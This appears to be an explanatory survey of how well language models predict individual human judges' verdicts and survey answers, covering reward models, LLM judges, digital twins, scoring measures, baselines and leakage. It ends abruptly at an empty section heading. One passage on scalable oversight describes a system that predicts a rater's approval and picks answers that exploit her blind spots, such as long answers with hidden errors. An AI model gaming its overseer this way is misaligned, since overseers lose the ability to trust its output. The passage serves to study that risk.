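# How accurately language models predict what a particular human judge would conclude

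## What does it mean to predict what a particular judge would conclude?

A language model is a program trained to predict which fragment of text comes next. Developers train it on trillions of fragments, adjusting billions of numbers in the program, called parameters, until it predicts well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Much of the training text records people giving opinions, rulings and reasons, so a language model can also be asked to predict human judgments, such as which of two answers a rater will prefer, what a respondent will tick on a survey, or how a court will decide. The prediction may concern people in general or one person, called the target judge whether or not they sit in a court.

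The difference shows up in small cases. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of disagreement among people who rate AI answers, reproduces two replies to the question "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One is 356 words long and works through a numbered list of factors. The other is 53 words long and says that it depends on personal preference. The study's raters disagreed about which was better. Suppose that three of them were Ruth, Samir and Joan (the names are invented). Ruth prefers the long answer because it helps her think through the choice. Samir and Joan prefer the short one because they don't think the question needs a long answer.

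A model could try to do one of three things: find the better answer, predict the consensus label (the verdict most raters gave, here the short answer), or predict Ruth's verdict (the long answer).

Identifying the better answer requires a standard outside the raters, such as a valid proof or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed. For necklaces there may be no such standard, and Zhang and colleagues trace many splits of this kind to taste rather than error. If Ruth takes a false statement for a true one, a model predicting her verdict should reproduce her mistake, even though a model looking for the better answer should disagree with her. Predicting the consensus label also differs from predicting Ruth's verdict, but the difference is less obvious because a model that always predicts the majority's choice will be right whenever she sides with the majority. If she does so on 80 pairs out of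 100, the model will score 80% on Ruth without using any information about her.

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem of personalising a model as finding the response y that maximises P(y | q, C), where q is the question and C is the data the model has about the person. If y is a verdict and the person is Ruth, this is the task of predicting Ruth's verdict. Without C, the model is estimating P(y | q), which is a prediction about an unspecified rater. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar setup in its experiments. A model receives a conversation and two candidate replies, predicts whether a given rater preferred the first, preferred the second or was neutral, and scores a point only if its prediction matches the rater's choice.

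### Reward models and LLM judges

Most of the methods that AI developers have built around human judgment are aimed at raters in general. Developers use ratings mainly for training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to their verdicts. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single score r. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

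A common way to fit the reward model, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The formula doesn't take into account who is judging. If the developers keep all three verdicts on the necklace answers, the best fit to that pair alone gives the short answer a probability of two thirds, a gap of about 0.7. But the standard practice, as Zhang and colleagues describe, is to reduce the verdicts to a majority vote first. Ruth's vote then disappears from the data, and training widens the gap as far as it can.

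An LLM judge is a language model that does the rater's job directly. It receives the question, the two answers and some instructions, and chooses which answer is better. Developers use LLM judges to compare models, build benchmarks and produce training data, because people cost more and take longer. He and colleagues observe that these judges are also mostly meant to match pooled preferences. Asking an LLM judge which answer is better is different from asking it which answer Ruth would pick.

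*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) distinguishes first-person from third-person judgments. Ruth's own verdict is a first-person judgment. An outsider who reads a description of Ruth and estimates what she would prefer makes a third-person judgment. A model that predicts Ruth's verdict always makes a third-person judgment. So does a human colleague who tries to predict it, which makes the colleague a natural point of comparison for the model.

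### Quick verdicts and considered ones

Ruth's verdict also depends on how long she has had. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) calls a judgment fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less and comes easily to most people. Slow judgments may involve long reasoning, research, experiments or discussion with others. The distinction depends on time and the use of outside information, not on the kind of thinking involved. Examples of slow judgments are a juror's verdict at the end of a trial, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's rating of a paper they have read carefully.

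*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page about the same project by Ought, a research organisation that took part in it, uses the example of a claim by Mitt Romney. He said that the state's government was cut while he was governor of Massachusetts, and didn't just grow more slowly. Anyone can guess in a few seconds whether that is true, but to be confident they would have to look up the figures and decide what counts as a cut, and doing so may change their verdict.

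A more idealized target is the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and someone to point out their biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes it as a possible definition of what AI systems should aim at, but expresses doubt that it is well defined for actual people. Nobody can record such an answer and check a prediction against it. Slow verdicts can be recorded, but Ought estimates that a single one could take five hours.

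This is why almost all tests of prediction use quick verdicts. In the study by He and colleagues, trained professionals took a median of 47 or 48 seconds, depending on the task, to read a short conversation and two replies and make a choice. That is slightly over the 30-second threshold and far less than an afternoon of checking. Survey respondents also mostly answer on the spot.

Court rulings and peer reviews are the obvious exceptions. But Evans and colleagues point out that these records don't include a quick verdict by the same person on the same case, or how much work went into the slow one. A reviewer may have spent ten minutes or two hours on a paper. So the records can't be used to measure how far a person's first impression differs from their settled view.

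Evans and colleagues collected fast and slow judgments from the same people. In one task, volunteers judged which of two quantities was larger, for instance whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next 60, and could revise it again over a further 180. In the other task, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, using a search engine, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The target of prediction was the individual's slow judgment, not the true answer, though even six minutes allows only modest reflection. The slow judgments improved on the fast ones by less than Evans and colleagues had expected, differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and they concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground.

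The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use a prediction in place of the person's own judgment. Ruth might like the long necklace answer at first, then notice on a second reading that it never recommends anything. A model that has learned her 45-second choices has learned her first reaction, but testing it against those choices can't show whether it can also predict her second.

### How a model learns about a person

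A model that has never encountered Ruth needs some information about her, and researchers usually supply it in one of three ways.

The simplest way to tell a model about a judge is a persona, a written description included in the prompt with the question. It may list the judge's age, occupation and politics, and include a few sentences the judge wrote about themselves. The model has to infer what someone like that would prefer. How well this can work depends on whether the description is relevant to the question. Descriptions often lack relevant information, a problem Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in predicting what they like to drink.

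A second way is to put examples of the person's past answers in the prompt. For Ruth, these would be earlier pairs of replies, each with the verdict she gave. The model's parameters don't change, so any pattern it picks up comes from the examples. For each prediction, He and colleagues use between one and eight examples, and in some versions they add a transcript of the rater explaining the choice aloud. When a person's record is too long for the prompt, a search step can select the entries most relevant to the new question, or another model can summarize the record. Liu and colleagues note that a summary loses detail and that a search may return the wrong entries.

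Prompts often combine a description of the person with their past answers. For survey prediction, *Aplaud* (2026) tells the model that it *is* a certain user, gives it a paragraph of background based on the user's details and earlier survey answers, and then asks it a new question with lettered options, from which it must choose one. Researchers call a language model a digital twin when it answers new questions as a particular person, based on an interview with that person or a set of their past answers.

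The third way, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Developers continue training it on the person's record, which stores the information in the parameters so that it doesn't have to be in the prompt. Adjusting every parameter for every person would take a lot of computation, so developers usually freeze the original model and train a small add-on. Liu and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. Each person can have a separate add-on, which fits that person more closely and keeps people's data apart but requires much more training and storage. Alternatively, everyone can share one add-on, with a marker that identifies each person's record.

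In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) fine-tuned models on the decisions of individual court judges who write in Hebrew. They first trained the models to predict the next token in the decisions, then trained them on instructions and responses generated from those decisions. They measured how closely the models' output matched the judge's wording, style and meaning. This is somewhat different from predicting verdicts, since a model could write much like a judge and still fail to predict which side the judge would favour.

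Many studies test several of these methods. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test for personalised models, compares a person's full history in the prompt, a summary of it, extracts found by search, and fine-tuning. It also includes a model that sees only the question. The comparison with this model matters most, because only the improvement over it can come from information about the person.

All three methods tell the model whom to imitate, but not how that person gets from their background to a verdict. In *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that models either pick this up from their general training or learn it from records of individuals, which are scarce. They instead train a model on prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price moves as they react to news. The model learns from how crowds react, and information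 about the particular person appears only in the prompt.

### Why the ability cuts both ways

AI systems produce far more work than people can read, and some of it is too difficult for the person checking it. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. Definitions emphasize different parts of this problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, about using limited human oversight effectively, and a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. One proposed method is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Comprehension Audits* also reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

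A good predictor of human verdicts would help with the shortage. An overseer could collect a few hundred verdicts from Ruth, let a model predict her verdicts on many thousands of further answers, and send her only the answers the model is unsure about. The gain could be larger if the predictions matched the verdicts she would reach after careful thought. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that makes thousands of human-like slow judgments every second, and suggest it could exceed human abilities while people could still follow what it was doing.

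The same predictor is just as useful for winning Ruth's approval. Suppose training rewards a system whenever Ruth approves of an answer. The system can draft twenty answers, predict her verdict on each and submit the one she is most likely to approve. If Ruth tends to miss errors in long answers, this selects for long answers with errors. A system that could predict only the average rater's verdict would not find this weakness unless most raters shared it. The system can exploit Ruth's weakness without any intention to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. Such a system would have no basis for distinguishing Ruth's blind spots from her good judgment.

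## How is accuracy measured, and what counts as a good score?

Researchers can score predictions about an individual in several ways, and the same predictions can score very well on one measure and very badly on another. For example, in a hypothetical survey, Ana and Ben each answer three questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ana answers 2, 4 and 6, and Ben answers 1, 4 and 7. A model predicts 2, 4 and 6 for both of them.

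### Closeness to the person's answers

The simplest measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of predictions that equal the person's answer:

exact-match accuracy = correct predictions / all predictions.

The model gets 3 out of 3 for Ana and 1 out of 3 for Ben, an average of 0.67. Exact matching suits answers with no natural order, such as a person's religion. He and colleagues use it for raters' choices between two replies. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, use it for most of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Exact matching is harsh on a 7-point scale, because if Ben answers 7, a prediction of 6 scores no better than a prediction of 1.

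Researchers who want to give partial credit for near misses use a different formula:

accuracy = 1 − MAD / range.

MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between prediction and answer. The range is the top of the scale minus the bottom, here 7 − 1 = 6. For Ben, the predictions are off by 1, 0 and 1, so MAD is 2/3 and accuracy is 1 − (2/3)/6 = 0.89. Accuracy for Ana is 1, so the average across the two is 0.94.

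Both formulas measure individual-level accuracy, because they compare each prediction with the same person's real answer. Comparing group averages is a much weaker test, because a model that predicted Ana's answers for Ben and Ben's for Ana would still match the averages exactly.

Papers tend to use "accuracy" both for scores that count only exact matches and for scores that give partial credit, so their figures aren't always comparable. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives partial credit and reports a best accuracy of 78.8% for digital twins that draw on a long-running German survey. Park and colleagues count only exact matches, and their best result without task-specific training is 72.8%, so the two figures don't show whose twins are better.

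Partial credit also makes it hard to get a low score. If a person answers 4 on a 7-point scale, a random guess is off by 12/7 points on average and scores 0.71. If the person answers 1, a random guess scores 0.50 on average. A model that always predicts 4 never scores below 0.50. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins on 19 new studies, and random guessing scored 0.629.

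A model that predicts scores near the middle of the scale for everyone can have a low average error without distinguishing between people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. The models did better for people whose real scores were near the middle. For people with very high or very low scores, they often predicted scores close to the middle, or did well at one end of a trait and badly at the other. An overall average would have hidden this, so Di Cursi and colleagues report errors separately for low, intermediate and high scorers. A quicker check is to divide the standard deviation of the predictions by the standard deviation of the real answers. A ratio below 1 means the model makes people look more alike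 than they are.

### Correlation across questions and across people

Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the answers, and ignores whether they are too high or too low overall. For predictions p and answers a, with averages p̄ and ā,

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²).

It runs from −1 to 1. What it reveals depends on which pairs of numbers go into it.

One option is to correlate the model's predictions with a single person's answers across questions. For Ben, the predictions differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2, and his answers differ from theirs by −3, 0 and 3, so r = 12/√(8 × 18) = 1. Ana's correlation is also 1. The model therefore has an average accuracy of 0.94 and a perfect correlation for each person, but its predictions do not distinguish Ana from Ben. It could have scored this well using only the fact that people tend to reject the first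 statement and accept the third.

Cross-person correlation takes a single question and correlates across people. It asks whether the model can tell who will answer higher and who lower. On the first question Ana answered 2 and Ben answered 1, but the model predicted 2 for both. Its predictions don't vary, the bottom of the formula is zero, and r is undefined. Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. (With only two people, r can only be 1, −1 or undefined, so a real test needs many more.)

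Now suppose a different model had predicted 3 for Ana and 2 for Ben on that question. Both predictions are wrong by one point, so accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.83, but the model correctly places Ana above Ben. Peng and colleagues found a similar case in real data. When they gave the model each person's full record instead of demographics alone, the cross-person correlation on a measure of how much people felt they lacked control rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

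Which measure matters more depends on how the prediction will be used. A prediction that replaces Ruth's verdict has to be close to it. But a model whose predicted scores are one point too high for each of two raters can still show which rater is more lenient.

Correlations across questions and across people can differ widely. Park and colleagues' participants played five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to give away. When the model knew only their demographics, the average correlation across games for each person was 0.56. Park and colleagues explain that a model can score well on this measure largely by knowing which games draw larger amounts. Within each game, the correlation across people was 0.04. Adding interviews and survey answers lowered the correlation across games to 0.45 but raised the correlation across people to 0.11, so which method was better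 depended on the measure.

Studies usually report an average of many correlations. Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues first convert each correlation with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), then average the z values and convert back. This gives extra weight to correlations near 1. A correlation of exactly 1 would make z infinite, so Park and colleagues replace it with 0.999999. With this method, nine people with a correlation of 0.5 and one with 0.999999 average 0.84, whereas their ordinary average is 0.55. Perfect correlations are more likely when each person supplies only a few answers, so averages of per-person correlations that are each based on five games deserve some caution.

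### What a predictor has to beat

A score means little unless we know what a less informed predictor would get on the same questions. Random guessing is the lowest baseline. It gives an exact match half the time on yes/no questions and a seventh of the time on a 7-point scale. On the 150 questions that Park and colleagues scored, which have varying numbers of options, it was right 35% of the time.

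A better comparison is the same model with no personal data, which shows how much accuracy the personal data adds. In Peng and colleagues' test, a model given the same prompt for everyone had an accuracy of 0.734. When it was also given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, its accuracy rose by only 0.014, to 0.748.

The next baseline up uses only demographics. If a model given a long record of someone's answers does no better than one given only their age, sex, education and politics, it may be predicting a typical member of a group. Peng and colleagues' demographics-only version scored 0.746, which was not significantly different from the score of the version with the full record.

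Another baseline predicts the most common answer to each question or, for ratings, the consensus label. In Park and colleagues' sample, the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and predictions from demographic prompts were right only 60.4% of the time. This baseline needs other people's answers to the question, which a predictor may not have, but those answers can come from a different sample. On the 132 questions that also appeared in two public editions of the survey, the most common answer in the 2022 edition was right 56.3% of the time, less than a point below the sample's own most common answer.

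The consensus label may include the target judge's own vote, which inflates its agreement with that judge when there are few raters, so a fair version leaves that vote out. Suppose Ruth, Samir and Joan each choose between two replies by flipping a coin. The majority disagrees with Ruth only if both of the others do, which happens a quarter of the time. The consensus label therefore matches her verdict 75% of the time, even though her choices are random.

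He and colleagues also look separately at the items on which a rater departed from the consensus. The consensus label is always the wrong prediction for these items, so a model can't get them right by following the majority. It could still get some right by luck, since a random guess among the study's three options would be right a third of the time.

When a prompt contains examples of Ruth's past verdicts, the model may learn things from them that aren't specific to Ruth, such as how the task works or how often raters choose "neutral". He et al. control for this by replacing her examples with another rater's, while keeping the model, the type of example and the number of examples the same. Any improvement that remains after the swap does not come from information specific to Ruth.

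The hardest of these baselines to beat may be always predicting the person's most frequent answer. If Ruth says "neutral" on 60 pairs out of 100, a program that always predicts "neutral" is right 60% of the time without reading any replies. The only information it uses about Ruth is which answer she gives most often. The predictions in He and colleagues' study, averaged over all configurations, did not significantly beat this baseline.

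Cohen's kappa builds an adjustment for lucky agreement into the score:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often predictions and answers would match if the two were unrelated but each option kept its overall frequency in both. On questions about facts and behaviour, Park and colleagues' predictions from demographic prompts matched 65% of answers, but their average kappa was 0.08, only slightly better than chance.

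Some predictors give probabilities instead of a single answer. For a yes/no question, the Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability of yes and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. A skill score compares this with a reference predictor:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference Brier score).

Park and colleagues measured skill against a reference predictor based on how the whole sample answered each question. Demographic prompts had a skill of 0.03, and prompts with both interviews and survey answers had 0.28. The demographic prompts' probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time. But good calibration doesn't show that the predictions reflect anything about the particular person. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is also well calibrated.

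### How consistent is the person?

People don't always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, participants gave the same answer to 79.5% of the 150 questions. This is their test-retest consistency, and many studies use it to put a model's accuracy in context:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's test-retest consistency.

With the averages above, normalised accuracy is 72.8/79.5, or about 0.92. It is this high partly because dividing by a number below 1 raises every score, including those of the baselines. Predicting the most common answer gets 0.75 and random guessing gets 0.44. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy beside test-retest consistency in their main text and leave the normalised figures to a supplement. The share of the gap that personal data closes is a more informative summary. Accuracy rises from 60.4%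 with demographics to 72.8% with personal data, which is 65% of the way to 79.5%.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose Ben says yes to some question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of his answers agree if both are yes (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are no (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so his test-retest consistency is 82%. A model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

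This happens because chance affects both of Ben's answers, whereas the prediction stays fixed. If he says yes with probability p, the normalised accuracy of always predicting yes is p/(p² + (1 − p)²). This is above 1 whenever p is between 0.5 and 1, and it peaks at about 1.21 when p is about 0.71. So a model can "predict Ben better than he predicts himself" by knowing which answer he gives more often.

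Correlations have a similar problem. On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, participants' two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.76. Under the usual assumption that each answer is a stable opinion plus independent noise, a model that knew the opinion exactly would have a correlation of √0.76, or 0.87, with the answers on one occasion. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

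corrected r = r / √(person's test-retest correlation × model's own repeat correlation).

Park and colleagues' model, given both interviews and survey answers, had a correlation of 0.64 on these questions. Its predictions from two runs had a correlation of about 0.99, so the corrected figure is 0.64/√(0.76 × 0.99), or 0.74.

Test-retest consistency can also be misleadingly high. For 131 questions, Park and colleagues compared their two-week correlations with reliability estimates from earlier surveys that interviewed the same people three times at two-year intervals. Their correlations averaged 0.81, while the earlier estimates averaged 0.73. Participants may have remembered some of their first answers, or the online format may have made them more consistent. If they remembered answers, they would look more consistent than they are, and a model's normalised accuracy would come out too low.

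Without a retest, we can't tell how much of a model's error comes from the person's own inconsistency. He and colleagues didn't collect retest data, which they name as a limitation. A score of 55% would be much more impressive for a rater who would repeat only 60% of her verdicts than for one who would repeat 95%.

### Leakage

All of these measures show how well the model predicts only if it doesn't already have the answer. Sometimes the answer is in the information about the person, or the model learned it during training, which researchers call leakage.

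Park and colleagues found that some survey questions closely matched questions in the interview they gave the model. For instance, both the survey and the interview asked whether the participant's mother had worked for at least a year while they were growing up. An older model correctly predicted 97% of answers to that survey question, with a normalised accuracy of 1.05. Park and colleagues used a language model to screen all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, checked its results by hand, and removed 27 survey questions from the scoring. Keeping them would have raised the accuracy of interview-based predictions from 69.4% to 72.4%.

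A language model read the transcripts of 200 participants and judged that, even after near-duplicate questions were removed, the interview stated the answer to about 10% of the remaining questions and implied it for another 31%. For example, someone who says they have been on disability benefits for 17 years implies that they have no supervisor at work. The resulting score is a fair measure of how well a system fills gaps in a record, but poor evidence that it could predict a fresh judgment. Political attitudes are a better test of that, since the interview stated the answer to only 2% of those questions.

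Predictions from survey answers raise the same issue, because neighbouring questions are often closely related. When Park and colleagues' model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, its input included their view of sex between young teenagers. For personality traits, however, they withheld every question about the trait. Kinzinger and Hartmann's test questions came from the same survey as their information about each person, and their best cross-person correlation was 0.59. Peng and colleagues, who tested twins on new studies, got 0.20. Resemblance between questions probably explains some of this gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the models, people and topics also differed.

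The timing of the questions can also affect measured accuracy. Park and colleagues gave a model survey answers from participants' first session and had it predict other answers from that session. When they scored the same predictions against answers from two weeks later, accuracy fell by 1.6 points for prompts with survey answers but by only 0.1 points for demographic prompts. A person's answers in one session may all reflect the same passing mood, which a model can pick up without learning anything lasting about the person.

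Leakage from training data is harder to detect because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins reproduce the default effect, people's tendency to keep the option already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment and none in a newly designed one, so they may have been repeating the published result. Training on a well-known result helps a model predict the average person, which can raise accuracy, but it doesn't help the model predict how one person differs from another. Cross-person correlation is therefore less vulnerable to this kind of leakage.

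That protection disappears if the training data include the individuals' own answers. Peng and colleagues published their dataset so that others could test new methods on it, and a later model may have trained on it. Keeping data private avoids this but makes a study harder to check. Peng and colleagues raised that objection to an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, saying that without access to the interviews, outsiders could not tell how much the test questions overlapped with them.

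## How well do models predict one person's survey answers?

Language models are fairly good at filling gaps in what they have been told about a person, but much worse at predicting how that person will react to something new. Most of the evidence comes from three large projects. Park and colleagues based predictions on long interviews, and a team at Columbia University based them on hundreds of survey answers. Both groups reported normalised accuracy close to 90%. A larger group that included most of the Columbia team then asked many of the same survey respondents new questions, and found that a long personal record added almost nothing to accuracy.

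### Predictions from two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which began by asking for the story of their life and moved on to family, work, money, health, politics and religion. They then filled in the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games.

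The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as each participant, and varied the information about that person in the prompt. The prompt never contained the person's own answer to the question.

| Information in the prompt | Survey accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Personality correlation | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
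| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

A short self-description was no more useful than demographics. Interviews and survey answers were equally useful overall, but interviews helped more with questions about background, work, religion and well-being, and survey answers helped more with questions about attitudes. Using both added about three points over using either alone.

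Other papers often quote lower figures for this study because its first results came from an older model, GPT-4o. Normalised accuracy with GPT-4o was 0.83 for interviews, 0.82 for survey answers and 0.86 for both. For demographics it was 0.71, although Kinzinger and Hartmann quote 0.74 from an earlier version. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised raw accuracy by about four points whether the prompt contained demographics or the full record. The full record beat demographics by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Opus 5.5, so the newer model doesn't seem to make much better use of the extra information about each person.

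The personality correlations look high partly because they run across one person's five trait scores: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a model can do well by predicting a typical profile. When Park and colleagues correlated scores across people for each trait, interview-based predictions averaged 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the participants' own retest. On the test's 5-point scale, predictions from demographics were off by an average of 0.65 points, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Using the full record reduced the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the retest. So the predictions do capture something about individual personalities, but less than a correlation of 0.86 suggests.

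In the games, personal data didn't reduce the error. Predicting the sample average for each game gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no version of the prompt did reliably better. Group results can hide this, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate. Given only demographics, the model predicted that 98% of people would cooperate. Given the full record, it predicted 70%, close to the real figure of 64%. But the cross-person correlation was only 0.04, so the model got the number of cooperators roughly right while barely predicting which people would cooperate.

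Park and two colleagues collected the data and ran the first analyses before they co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people.

### Predictions from 500 survey answers

Interviews are private and hard to share, so the Columbia team (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, from survey questions. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning, financial knowledge and economic choices, along with classic experiments on judgment and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. A fourth session repeated the experiments and the buying decisions, 88 questions in all. Together, the four sessions took participants nearly two and a half hours on average.

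GPT-4.1 mini received each person's other answers as text and predicted their answers to the repeated questions, which covered the experiments and prices. Its accuracy was 71.7%, with partial credit for near misses. Dividing this by the participants' test-retest consistency of 81.7% gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

By comparison, random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% after the same normalisation. The digital twins' accuracy was a little over halfway between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. Toubia and colleagues did not test a version that knew only demographics, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement over guessing came from the several hundred other answers.

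Twins built in about a dozen other ways, including with different models, data formats and instructions to reason step by step, all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. This suggests that the prompt's wording and format were not limiting the accuracy of the predictions.

Some errors were large and went in one direction. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. A company using the twins to find people who would refuse would have missed nearly all of them, even though the twins' normalised accuracy seems close to perfect.

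### The same people, new questions

Peng and colleagues then invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They preregistered the studies, publishing the outcomes and basic analysis in advance. The topics included political news, privacy, hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and the creativity of ideas. In total, 1,784 people took part, many in several studies. This was a harder test than the earlier one because much of the material was new to both the models and the participants.

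Each twin received the person's full record, about 128,000 characters of questions and answers, and answered the same new questions as the person. The researchers compared the twins' answers with those of three predictors that had less information.

| Information in the prompt | Individual-level accuracy | Cross-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
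| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a 7-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means an average error of 1.51 points. The average error was 1.60 points for the model with no personal data and 1.52 for the model with demographics. The hundreds of extra questions therefore made practically no difference for someone who needs the person's actual answer.

They made more difference to the correlation. The model with no personal data gets a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version. A correlation of 0.197 is still weak. If answers and predictions both follow a bell curve, the model correctly predicts which of two randomly picked people will answer higher about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographics alone and 50% for a coin flip.

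Correlations were above average for questions about cognitive skills, personality and people's dealings with technology, and below average for questions about politics and questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others. On the latter, the twins leaned towards the respectable answer.

The team used GPT-4.1 as the base model and checked whether the result would change with GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini, a version of GPT-4.1 that it fine-tuned on the original dataset, or Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour. GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off had the best correlation, 0.232.

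### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also identified five patterns in the errors. Park and colleagues later checked their own predictions for the same patterns, so their results show which ones persist when a model has interviews as well as survey answers.

Digital twins are too much alike, which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In an extreme example from the original dataset, people were split between a safer lottery with a smaller prize and a riskier one with a larger prize, but every twin chose the safer one. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions from demographics matched a generic model's answer 75% of the time and the person's own answer only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers added, predictions matched the generic model's answer 64% of the time and the person's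 own answer 73% of the time.

The second distortion is stereotyping. For instance, a twin of a conservative who favours strict gun control might still give the answer the model would predict for conservatives in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-record twins' answers were on average 0.132 away from those of demographics-only twins and 0.252 away from the real people's. This difference doesn't by itself show stereotyping, because even a very good twin could be closer to another prediction than to the person. People's answers contain momentary noise that no model could predict, whereas two predictions from the same model share many of their errors. Better evidence for stereotyping is that the full record barely improved accuracy. Park and colleagues found strong stereotyping when the model had only a self-written paragraph, but when it had both interviews and survey answers, its predictions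 matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the demographic guess 69% of the time.

Accuracy also differs between groups, which is called representation bias. The Columbia twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points when predictions were based on demographics and 2.7 points when they were based on the full record. Some of the gap may exist because some groups give less stable answers, as participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups.

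The twins' answers had ideological biases too. They were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the answers of the people the twins represented, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, and expressed more trust in people. The twins also gave ideas lower creativity ratings for coming from humans. Park and colleagues found almost no lean towards either political party in their predictions, but the version that used both interviews and survey answers still overestimated how much participants trusted other people.

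The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, has been the hardest to reduce. Twins know more and reason better than the people they simulate. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, while the participants' estimates varied with whether the question first mentioned a high or low number. In the new studies, the twins also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product to a choice makes a similar but better product more popular. Park and colleagues measured hyper-rationality in their games by how far predictions leaned towards the choices that would earn a player the most money. Interviews and survey answers did not reduce it.

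Hyper-rationality matters more here than it would for an opinion poll, because a model often has to predict the judge's errors. A model that can't set aside what it knows will tend to predict that the judge spots mistakes the judge would miss.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

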